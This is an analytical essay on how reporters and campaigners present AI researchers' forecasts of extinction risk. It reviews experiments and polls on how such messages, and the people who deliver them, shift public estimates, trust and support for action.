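The Journalist's Resource, a site that advises reporters on using research, notes that no set threshold defines a consensus and recommends giving numbers where possible. Reporters covering AI still have to choose which numbers to give. A single share is the easiest to repeat, such as "Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or similar disempowerment." This shows that the concern is not confined to a fringe, but readers can easily remember it as "half of researchers expect extinction". The same answers also support the headline "Most AI researchers put the risk at 5% or lower", which is equally true and sounds much more reassuring. Neither headline shows how much the share depends on the cut-off.

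The reporter could instead give the spread: "Of every 100 researchers who answered, just over 50 put the chance at 5% or less and 47 put it at 10% or more. Some said zero, and others were nearly certain." This makes it hard to think that researchers are all calm or all panicked, and it shows that experts do not know the answer. But the message is longer, and people may share it less. In an analysis of over 2 million social media posts about scientific findings, people shared the more uncertain posts less often, and an experiment gave the same result. Readers can also pick whichever end of the range suits them. The spread also looks more exact than it is, because researchers might answer differently if the question were reworded.

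A third option is to report agreement on a narrower proposition: "70% of AI researchers want society to give AI safety research more priority." This comes closest to a climate consensus message, because it needs no interpretation of probabilities and concerns something a government can act on. But it leaves out the researchers' reasons. Someone who considers extinction impossible but worries about chatbots giving dangerous medical advice may well be among the 70%, so the figure, though accurate, would mislead readers under a headline about extinction. "More" could also mean a slight increase or a tenfold one.

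The spread of forecasts is the best of these messages for informing people about the risk itself, because the disagreement is the most important thing to know about expert opinion on extinction. The 70% figure belongs in a story about policy. A reporter with room for both could give the forecasts first and then the recommendation, and explain that they answer different questions.

### Whether to use these figures to persuade

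One argument for citing expert opinion in a campaign is that few people can judge arguments about advanced AI for themselves. Someone who believes that only a few cranks are worried is mistaken about something relevant to her decision, and a survey figure can correct her. Kerr and Wilson call correcting people's mistakes about scientists "a worthwhile endpoint in itself", even if their other beliefs stay the same. A campaigner who doesn't mention expert opinion also leaves people to judge the field by whichever researchers appear most often in the news.

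Campaigners may present divided expert opinion as a consensus. Kabat (2017), in *Taking distrust of science seriously*, warns that scientists who pretend to agree on controversial issues risk increasing public distrust. On AI, anyone can quickly expose the pretence by finding a Turing Award winner who disagrees. People who feel misled may then dismiss experts' real concern too.

Even when experts do agree, their expertise may not be the reason. Sandman (2017) argues on his website about risk communication that experts' judgements of what is important often influence their views of what is true, and that a claimed consensus may owe little to what they know. This is a fair objection to the 70% figure, because training neural networks teaches people a lot about how AI fails but little about whether a government should spend extra money on AI safety or on hospitals.

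In *Beyond counting climate consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues argue that repeatedly trying to prove agreement on minimal claims distracts from more urgent questions of values and policy. Two people can both accept a 5% chance of extinction from AI and still disagree about whether it justifies slowing AI if doing so delays new medicines, and a survey of researchers won't settle that disagreement. But the size of the risk matters to both of them, and it is far less settled than the cause of global warming, so reporting what researchers think about it is less of a distraction than repeating the 97% consensus figure on climate.

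Campaigners could avoid most of these problems by saying that researchers disagree about AI, and that many of them cannot rule out a disaster. Climate campaigners, by contrast, ask people to believe something because nearly all scientists do. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and they would hardly feel safe if half the inspectors saw at least a 10% chance of one. This argument doesn't depend on a consensus, but listeners have to accept that a risk can deserve action even when many experts think it is small.

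## Experiments that tell people about AI extinction risk

In 2024, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young tested ten arguments for AI extinction risk on members of the American public. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, ranked last. Grace calls the test "small and scrappy" in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, but few if any other experiments have compared expert opinion on AI extinction risk with other reasons to worry.

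About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person first gave the probability that very advanced AI "causes humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. Ten of the texts were real arguments that AI might threaten humanity. Grace and Young introduced the eleventh, a control, in the same way, but it was only about AI's likely contribution to making music.

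In the main round, 65% of people gave the same probability twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise across the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. The most effective arguments were about human affairs getting out of control, for example because AI helps people invent dangerous technologies faster, or because events speed up until nobody can direct them. Arguments that compare AI to a rival species were less effective. The argument from expert opinion did worse than the text about music, which came third from last and had nothing to do with danger.

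AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* presents the expert argument in two steps. The first is that the people best placed to judge the risk are AI researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI risk, relevant social scientists and some others. The second is that the median members of these groups often "put substantial credence (e.g. 5%) on human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI". The 5% matches the median answer AI researchers gave Grace and colleagues in 2023.

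Grace and Young ran the polls while writing the list, which they published on 13 August 2024 (Grace and Young, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*), so the answers probably date from that summer. The copy on the AI Impacts blog gives the figure as "0.4% to 5%", but a reader who commented on the results quoted the version with 5% alone, and participants most likely saw that one. If they saw the range instead, the experts would have seemed even less worried.

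### How an expert figure can lower people's estimates

The same reader suggested that the 5% figure had caused the poor result through anchoring. Participants' first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A participant who puts the chance of disaster at 24%, and then reads that experts call 5% substantial, learns that experts are less worried than she is. That gives her a good reason to lower her estimate, although Grace and Young meant the argument to alarm her.

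Suppose people's second answer is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on their own first estimate and 30% on the figure they have just read. These weights are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this message.

new = 0.7 × own + 0.3 × 5

A person who began at 24% would end at 18.3%, one who began at 11% would end at 9.2%, and one who began at 1% would rise to 2.2%. The same message would therefore raise every estimate below 5%, lower every estimate above 5%, and leave an estimate of 5% unchanged. Since the median was 11%, more people would lower their estimates than raise them. Different weights would change the size of these moves but not their direction.

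The group average follows the same rule, so it would also fall from 24% to 18.3%. It would fall just as far if a random 30% of people adopted the experts' 5% and the other 70% ignored it, instead of everyone shifting a little. This second pattern may be closer to how people behave, given how many participants repeated their first answer.

The formula also describes someone who is learning sensibly from experts. If she trusts her own judgement somewhat more than theirs, her new estimate should fall between the two numbers. This would be anchoring in the strict sense only if an irrelevant 5% moved her estimate as much. Grace and Young's test cannot distinguish learning from anchoring because their text about music contained no matching number, unlike the text about dentists in the 27-country climate experiment.

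Either way, the result depends heavily on which number a message contains. The table applies the same illustrative weights to three figures from the 2023 survey of researchers: the median forecast of 5%, the average of about 16%, and the 47% share who gave a chance of at least 10%.

| First estimate | After reading "5%" | After reading "16%" | After reading "47%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 5.5% | 14.8% |
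| 11% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 21.8% |
| 24% | 18.3% | 21.6% | 30.9% |

The 47% is a share of researchers, so a careful reader would not average it with her own probability of extinction. She might still raise her estimate if she had expected a smaller share. A careless reader might raise his just because 47 is a large number. If readers do this, a newspaper could raise or lower their estimates by choosing between two accurate headlines about the same survey.

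### How much the last place means

The expert argument may have come last by luck. With 500 people and eleven texts, only about 45 people read each one. Even if all eleven had the same effect, with 20% of readers going up and 15% going down, chance would typically leave the worst text with about nine percentage points more people going down than up. The gap between the last text and the others would therefore have to be large to mean much.

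Anchoring cannot explain the whole ranking either. Three other arguments also did poorly, though none of them includes a percentage: that nobody understands how AI systems work inside, that competition could lead to results no one wants, and that large changes bring large risks. Grace and Young had thought these three weak from the start, so people may have found them unconvincing.

The answer format also made a big difference. Some people typed a number, others moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People using sliders changed their answers more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People using buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Young's explanation is that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. To calculate averages, Grace treated each button as roughly the geometric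 mean of its range, which is about 11% for the 5–25% button. The overall median of 11% may partly result from that choice.

Buttons could also hide the effect that anchoring predicts. In the worked example, one person drops from 24% to 18.3% and another from 11% to 9.2%. Each would press the 5–25% button both times, so neither would appear to have changed their estimate.

People's first estimates may not be firm beliefs. College graduates in an earlier survey gave a far lower risk of extinction when asked for odds instead of a percentage. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute was surprised by the size of that effect, but thought that experts were probably less affected because most had already formed a view. Most members of the public have not, and the same reasoning suggests that they will take cues from whatever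 is on the page. A fall from 24% to 18% might then reflect a better idea of what sort of number to write down, with no change in how worried the person is, which Grace and Young did not ask about.

The control text casts doubt on the test's other measure, which was how compelling people found each text. People rated the control, which was about music, the third most compelling of the eleven, although it gave no reason to fear extinction. Perhaps they were reasonably convinced that AI will change music. Other answers are harder to explain, such as that of one participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to zero.

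In the first round, which was much smaller, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would happen about once in 80 tries. Grace and Young now think the cause was a short list of counterarguments under each argument. The counterargument for expert opinion was that most of these groups have never shown any skill at forecasting, and none has shown it for speculative events more than five years away. Estimates rose overall in the two later rounds that Grace reports running without the counterarguments.

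Grace and Young did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so the rounds may have differed in other ways. But their explanation is plausible, and it matters outside the survey because people who hear on the news that experts fear extinction will usually hear from a sceptic too, often in the same segment.

### What headlines do

Larger experiments have found that material about extinction does increase people's sense of the risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, all American except for 1,500 British participants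 in the second.

Each treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines, all about either extinction and other catastrophes, AI's present harms, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

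The table shows how much reading the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The earlier experiment is the February one for the capability ratings and the May one for the other two ratings.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
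| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first row shows a clear effect in both experiments. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the chance findings that come with testing so many. Both increases in the first row remained statistically significant after the correction, as did the 0.18 in the second row. The −0.42, the only sign of distraction in the table, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. These results therefore give little support to the complaint about distraction, at least for people who have just read five headlines.

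An increase of 0.25 is about 6% of the distance from one end of a five-point scale to the other. That is small, but in the large American climate experiment, the 97% message increased worry by only 0.10 on a seven-point scale, or less than 2% of the distance. The comparison is rough because one question was about what AI might do and the other was about feelings. When Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's capability on a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 and was not statistically significant after the correction.

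People in every group rated existential harm as less likely than present harm. The ten-year limit may explain some of this, since a person who expects a catastrophe in 2060 could give it a low rating. More surprisingly, they rated the *impact* of existential risks about as high as that of present ones. Job losses seem far less serious than the end of humanity, so many people were probably not picturing literal extinction when they answered.

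These experiments compared reading a set of headlines with reading none, so they cannot show how much expert opinion contributed to the effect. Readers might have responded to the reported opinions of researchers, to a description of how AI could escape human control, or just to seeing the subject five times in a row.

### A talk at Harvard

The biggest reported shift in opinion comes from the study with the weakest design. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, gives the results of surveys taken before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand,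 and the audience asked questions at the end.

Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. These figures make the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, and the median moved up by only one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one, and six chose a lower one.

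People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits the idea that people without a settled view are easier to persuade, although ten people are too few to conclude much about experts.

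The audience was unusual even for Harvard. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the undergraduates in a 2024 survey at the university. Audience members were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without interference, which must have raised some estimates both before and after the talk.

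Without a control group, Kestin and Soares cannot tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The forty people who answered only the first survey may also have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. Surveying a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it would be a fairly easy improvement. Nobody would then see the same question twice, although the pressure to agree would remain.

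Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of such risks, used a similar design in early 2023 with people who had not chosen to hear about AI. She recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people online and divided them into ten groups of 50. Each group read or watched one news item or video. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it by about five points more than articles did. The study had no control group that saw something unrelated, so some of the 6.8-point increase may come from people noticing what the study was about. Noah Wilson's pilot study is even weaker evidence because it relied on people to report how their own views had changed. In it, 52% said that a three-minute article had made them moderately or much more concerned about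 catastrophic risks.

These increases are several times the 1.3 points that Grace and Young found. The material was longer and often more vivid, much of it presented a single alarming case, and it pushed only toward higher estimates. The title of Soares's book implies that disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, a far higher risk than most of his audience believed in, so anchoring and honest persuasion would both raise their estimates. The expert argument in the AI Impacts test gave people a figure below their own, so the two results are consistent.

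### A higher estimate is not the same as action

Campaigners usually want people to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician, and a higher p(doom) may not lead them to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked directly which messages would make people most likely to act. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper is openly about how to mobilise the public on AI.

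A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important.

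Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth. Chance probably had little effect on the result, since respondents saw each message about 3,500 times in total.

This result is weaker evidence about the theme than it seems, though, because three sentences stood for the whole subject of extinction. One badly chosen sentence can lower a whole theme's score. The mental health messages scored poorly mainly because of a line about AI as a therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, people picked the mental health messages as the best and the worst about equally often. The extinction theme might also have scored higher with a better sentence.

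The ranking also only compares the six themes with each other. The survey had no group that saw no message, and even the last-place theme may motivate people. Respondents were guessing about their own behaviour, since no one had to sign or send anything, and the focus groups show how unreliable such guesses can be. People cared deeply about jobs, the top-ranked theme, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

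Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they find it hard to care about dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The message test did not measure any of these. Its results give some reason to doubt the first, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve death on a huge scale, did better than messages about extinction. The third explanation fits the results best, since jobs and children are part of almost everyone's life.

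Within the two strongest themes, messages that described a concrete risk did better than appeals to expert consensus. This may not hold for extinction, because people have no experience of it to draw on and have more reason to ask what experts think.

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI. One article was frightening, one stressed promising work on reducing the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article most increased both people's sense of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing.

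The pattern was different for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful one did so at least as much as the frightening one. Roniger's analysis suggests that readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work and to find the article credible. She warns that she tested too many things without firm predictions. She also used only one article of each kind, so other differences between the articles may have affected the results. Still, it makes sense that people support a remedy partly because they expect it to help, so believing the risk is high may not be enough to make them support regulation.

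People can also want action when they think the probability of extinction is quite low. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the audience agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower figure. In July 2026, focus groups run by Engagious supported six specific AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Company leaders' warnings had convinced the liberals in those groups but not the conservatives. If people already support a policy for other reasons, raising their p(doom) from 11% to 12% is unlikely to change much.

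### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have told a random sample of people what AI researchers think about extinction and then measured the effect on their perceived consensus, their own estimates and their support for action. The closest experiments, in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, measured perceived consensus but were about AI's benefits. Grace and Young used an expert figure on extinction but did not ask people how many experts they thought were worried.

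Such an experiment would be straightforward to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to six groups, which would read:

- nothing
- an unrelated fact that includes the figure 5%
- that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%
- that 47% of those researchers put it at 10% or more
- the full spread of the researchers' answers
- that the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage

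The last figure, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, is for a disaster much smaller than extinction, but it is far higher than the public's own estimate for that disaster. If anchoring occurs, seeing this figure would raise people's estimates of extinction risk too, while seeing the 5% would lower most of them. The second group's answers would show how much of that drop comes from the number alone.

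Testing whether the 5% message raises low estimates and lowers high ones requires comparison groups, because high answers tend to fall and low answers to rise even when people read nothing in between. Someone with no settled view might make an unusually high guess of 60% the first time and answer 35% the second. Someone who first answers zero can only stay there or go up. The message has an effect of its own only if its readers move towards 5% more than the other groups do.

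To measure perceived consensus, the researchers could ask how many out of 100 AI researchers would put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Only people who have just read the 47% figure can copy the answer. If many of those who read about the 5% median forecast answer "5", news reports that quote it are probably also leading readers to mistake a forecast for a share of researchers.

In the climate experiments, consensus messages had a standardised effect of about 0.1 or less on people's own beliefs and worry. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of the six groups, or nearly 10,000 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. With 45 people per group, as in the AI Impacts test, the effect would have to be about 0.6 for researchers to have the same chance of detecting it.

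Perceived consensus and personal estimates could well move in opposite directions. Suppose a person thinks that one researcher in ten takes extinction seriously, and her own estimate of the risk is 24%. From the full spread of answers, she learns that nearly half of researchers put the chance at 10% or more and that the median is 5%. She might reasonably conclude that concern is far more common among experts than she had thought, but that the danger is smaller than she had feared. The gateway belief model doesn't clearly predict how her support for action would change, so the researchers would have to measure support directly, preferably by giving people a chance to send a real message to their representative and by asking them again a month later.

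## Who delivers the warning

None of the experiments on AI extinction risk compared one speaker with another. Outside a survey, a warning usually comes from a particular person, such as a university scientist, the head of an AI company or an employee who has just resigned. Listeners have good reason to treat the same warning differently depending on who gives it.

People who hear a warning about AI have to judge how much the speaker knows, whether the speaker is honest, and what the speaker stands to gain or lose. A university scientist may understand neural networks as well as anyone and earn nothing from selling them, but hasn't seen the models that companies have yet to release. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the big AI labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later ones months in advance. A company head knows about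 those models but has a fortune at stake. A departing employee has some inside knowledge and has given up a salary, but listeners may suspect a grudge or a wish for attention.

### How suspicion weakens a warning

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and then hears someone say that it does. How much she should change her estimate depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to say this if it were true than if it were false.

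Reed Orchinik and colleagues, in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked people about two traits that affect this. Skill (s) is the chance that an unbiased speaker reaches the right answer. Bias (b) is the chance that a speaker takes a fixed position whatever the evidence. For a speaker whose bias is towards alarm, the chance of a warning is

if the danger is serious: b + (1 − b) × s

if it is not: b + (1 − b) × (1 − s)

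With a skill of 80% and a bias of 10%, the chance of a warning is 82% if the danger is serious and 28% if it isn't, so the warning is 2.9 times as likely if the danger is serious. This raises the listener's odds that the danger is serious from 1:9 to 2.9:9, or from a probability of 10% to 25%. The table repeats the calculation for other speakers. All the numbers are invented.

| How the listener sees the speaker | Warns if danger is serious | Warns if it is not | Her new estimate |
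|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 80%, bias towards alarm 10% | 82% | 28% | 25% |
| Skill 60%, bias towards alarm 10% | 64% | 46% | 13% |
| Skill 80%, bias towards alarm 60% | 92% | 68% | 13% |
| Skill 80%, bias towards reassurance 60% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

A warning hardly changes a listener's mind if she suspects the speaker of exaggerating, even if she thinks he is an excellent engineer. It persuades her most when it comes from someone she expected to reassure her, because he warns only when he isn't following his bias. If he were more biased towards reassurance, he would warn less often, but his warnings would be no less convincing.

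### What agreement tells people about scientists

Orchinik and colleagues found that a message about scientific consensus changes what people think of the scientists. In their main experiment, 847 of the 2,545 American participants were told nothing about climate scientists except the level of agreement. Participants imagined surveys in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, they rated from 0 to 100 their own belief in human-caused climate change and the skill and bias of climate scientists on each side.

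In the group of 847, each extra point of agreement raised people's own belief by 0.24 points, the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 and their perceived bias by 0.11. Going from 50% to 97% agreement would therefore add about 11 points to belief, 7 to perceived skill and 5 to perceived bias. Perceived skill and bias may rise together because an outsider who sees only the percentage can't tell whether scientists agree because they are good at finding the truth or because they all lean the same way.

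Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changes in how people saw the scientists, mostly in how skilled they seemed, accounted for 45% of the effect of agreement on climate belief. In two further samples, of 521 and 1,446 people, the shares were 40% and 9%. These estimates vary so widely that they better support the existence of this route than any particular size for it. They also share a weakness with the later links in the gateway model, because people who raise one rating as scientific agreement rises may tend to raise the others too.

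The other 1,698 participants provide better evidence, because Orchinik and colleagues randomly assigned what each participant read before answering. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised the perceived skill of the agreeing scientists by 2.1 points and belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points. A paragraph on how scientific institutions restrain bias raised perceived skill by about as much but had no clear effect on belief in human-caused climate change. Neither paragraph did much to reduce perceived bias, even though the second was about bias.

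In the group of 847, 26% tended to lower their belief as agreement among the scientists rose. When agreement went from 97% to 99%, 54% lowered their belief, but two extra points of agreement would be expected to raise belief by only about half a point on average, so small slips on the 100-point scale could explain many of those drops. Such slips are less likely to explain the 26%, which is based on each person's answers at all five levels of agreement. Changes in how people rated the scientists' skill helped predict who would lower their belief, but party, age and education did not.

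Wider agreement could therefore be of limited help to a group that people trust less. If a listener thinks that AI researchers exaggerate to attract funding, hearing the same warning from a hundred of them is little better than hearing it from one, because they would all have the same motive. The results also suggest that the listener would need a reason to think the researchers skilled or honest, as well as knowing how many are worried. A figure such as the 47% who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment might even make AI researchers look less skilled, since people in the climate experiment rated scientists as less skilled when they were divided.

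### How people see AI scientists

Americans think less of AI scientists than of other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Respondents rated 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5, about whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their mistakes, and whether their work is beneficial. The 2025 survey had 1,716 respondents, and the 2023 survey on climate scientists had 1,538. The table gives the average ratings for credibility and prudence, with higher scores more favourable.

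| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility: competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Credibility: trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Credibility: share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence: avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Prudence: don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Prudence: don't feel superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |

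Walter and colleagues conclude that prudence, specifically the belief that AI science has unintended consequences, drives the negative view of AI scientists. That belief contributes, but it is only part of the problem. AI scientists did get their lowest score on that statement, but they trailed scientists in general by more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and were almost level with them on the other two prudence statements. Averaged over three statements each, the gap with scientists in general in 2025 was about 0.46 for credibility and 0.23 for prudence. The gaps with climate scientists were much closer to each other, at 0.49 for credibility and 0.44 for prudence.

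The credibility gap was smallest for competence, so most of the doubt about AI scientists seems to concern their honesty and values. A paragraph modeled on the one about the history of climate science may therefore be less effective for AI, because the original worked by making scientists seem more skilled.

The difference looks larger in percentages than in average ratings. In 2024, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 28% of Americans agreed that AI scientists were trustworthy, compared with 54% for climate scientists and 59% for scientists in general. Only 12% had "a great deal" or "a lot" of trust in AI scientists to act in the best interest of people like them, against 36% for scientists in general. But many of the 72% who did not agree that AI scientists were trustworthy took neither side. The average rating for trustworthiness was 2.99, almost exactly the middle of the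 scale, so about as many people must have disagreed as agreed.

People can also believe AI scientists' warnings because they doubt the scientists' prudence. In the 2024 survey, 59% agreed that AI scientists' work creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. When an AI scientist says that the technology could get out of control, this confirms what these people already suspected. Low trust would weaken a reassuring message, such as a promise that a new model is safe, more than it would weaken a warning.

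Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) give some support to this idea in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. They surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and sorted them by how much authority they gave science, based on their trust in scientific knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society. About 75% of those who gave science the most authority supported AI research, compared with 50% of those who gave it the least. The two groups differed much less on risk, with 48% of those who gave science the most authority and 53% of those who gave it the least seeing AI as highly risky for society.

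Political loyalties affect trust in AI scientists less than they affect trust in climate scientists. On the 5-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023, but the gap for AI scientists in 2025 was only 0.28. AI scientists therefore don't face the large disadvantage that climate scientists have when speaking to conservatives, but trust in them is only lukewarm across the political spectrum.

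### Whom people say they would trust

Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans for the Future of Life Institute seems to contradict the Annenberg results. When asked whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety, 69% named either AI researchers at universities or non-profits, or international bodies (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Far fewer named AI companies or their leaders.

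The 69% and the Annenberg figure of 28% can both be right. The institute's figure combines several sources, one of which has nothing to do with AI researchers. Its respondents also chose from a list, and people can choose university researchers as the best source available without thinking them especially trustworthy. The list also separated researchers by employer, while Annenberg asked about AI scientists without saying where they worked, so some of its respondents may have pictured an engineer at OpenAI.

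The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral pollster. When it announced that campaign, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, appealed to the public's views, saying that AI companies had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable. Bryson Gillette weighted the sample to match the population, so who answered is less of a concern than the descriptions they read. One description said that critics warned of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, and that many AI researchers thought it might arrive within months or weeks of human-level AI. It also mentioned "enormous benefits". The reference to researchers could have led respondents to think of them as a natural source of guidance.

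One respondent in five trusted nobody on the list. According to Bryson Gillette, this rose to 30% among people who were very concerned about the long-term effects of AI, and to 35% among people who had never used it. A campaigner trying to reach the most worried people may therefore find that many won't listen to any expert. Unusually, people who knew least about what AI can already do trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers, and the executives and engineers of AI companies equally.

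### A scientist or a journalist

People may say they trust one source more than another and still respond to both in the same way. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* by randomly assigning 2,142 Americans to read nothing or one of four short texts. Two texts explained that AI can save energy and cut emissions, and the other two explained how much electricity AI consumes. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a news outlet.

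Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The positive text raised this by 20.4 points when it came from the scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news outlet. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from the scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news outlet. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the many things Brodeur and colleagues measured, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that difference could easily be chance.

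The content of the texts influenced people's views far more than the source did. Although the negative texts dealt only with energy, they made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general.

Despite these results, the messenger could still matter for a warning about extinction. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither messenger had an obvious reason to mislead. Other people can also measure electricity use, so a reader who learns that AI uses as much power as a small country can assume that somebody would have objected if it were false. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in this way, so the reader has to rely more on the forecaster's judgement and honesty. A fairer test for AI risk would include a speaker with money at stake.

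### Warnings from company leaders

Americans generally trust scientists far more than business leaders. In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 70% of Americans had at least moderate trust in scientists to act in the interest of people like them. In the center's earlier surveys, the figure was 49% for journalists and 30% for business leaders.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has warned about extinction for longer than most. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the polling firm Slingshot Strategies, reports spoken answers given by 1,087 American adults in March and April 2026. Slingshot quoted Musk's view that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" His warning impressed many respondents, but a majority did not trust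 him to manage the danger. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he warned about. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited to the job than most.

Trusting somebody to manage a risk is different from believing that the risk exists. A person who answers "no" might think Musk is wrong about AI, or that he is right but too reckless to be in charge of it. Nearby questions may also have affected the answers. Slingshot asked about an incident in which Musk's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of women and children, which outraged many people. If it asked its questions in the order it published them, respondents had this incident in mind when they judged Musk's trustworthiness.

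A 75-year-old woman in New Jersey, quoted in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), called Musk "hugely intelligent" but also "deeply flawed" and "self-serving". Apparently the same woman said that many AI companies were trying to do good but might take shortcuts on safety because profit came first. Both remarks resemble the Annenberg pattern, in which AI scientists lose more points on trustworthiness than on competence.

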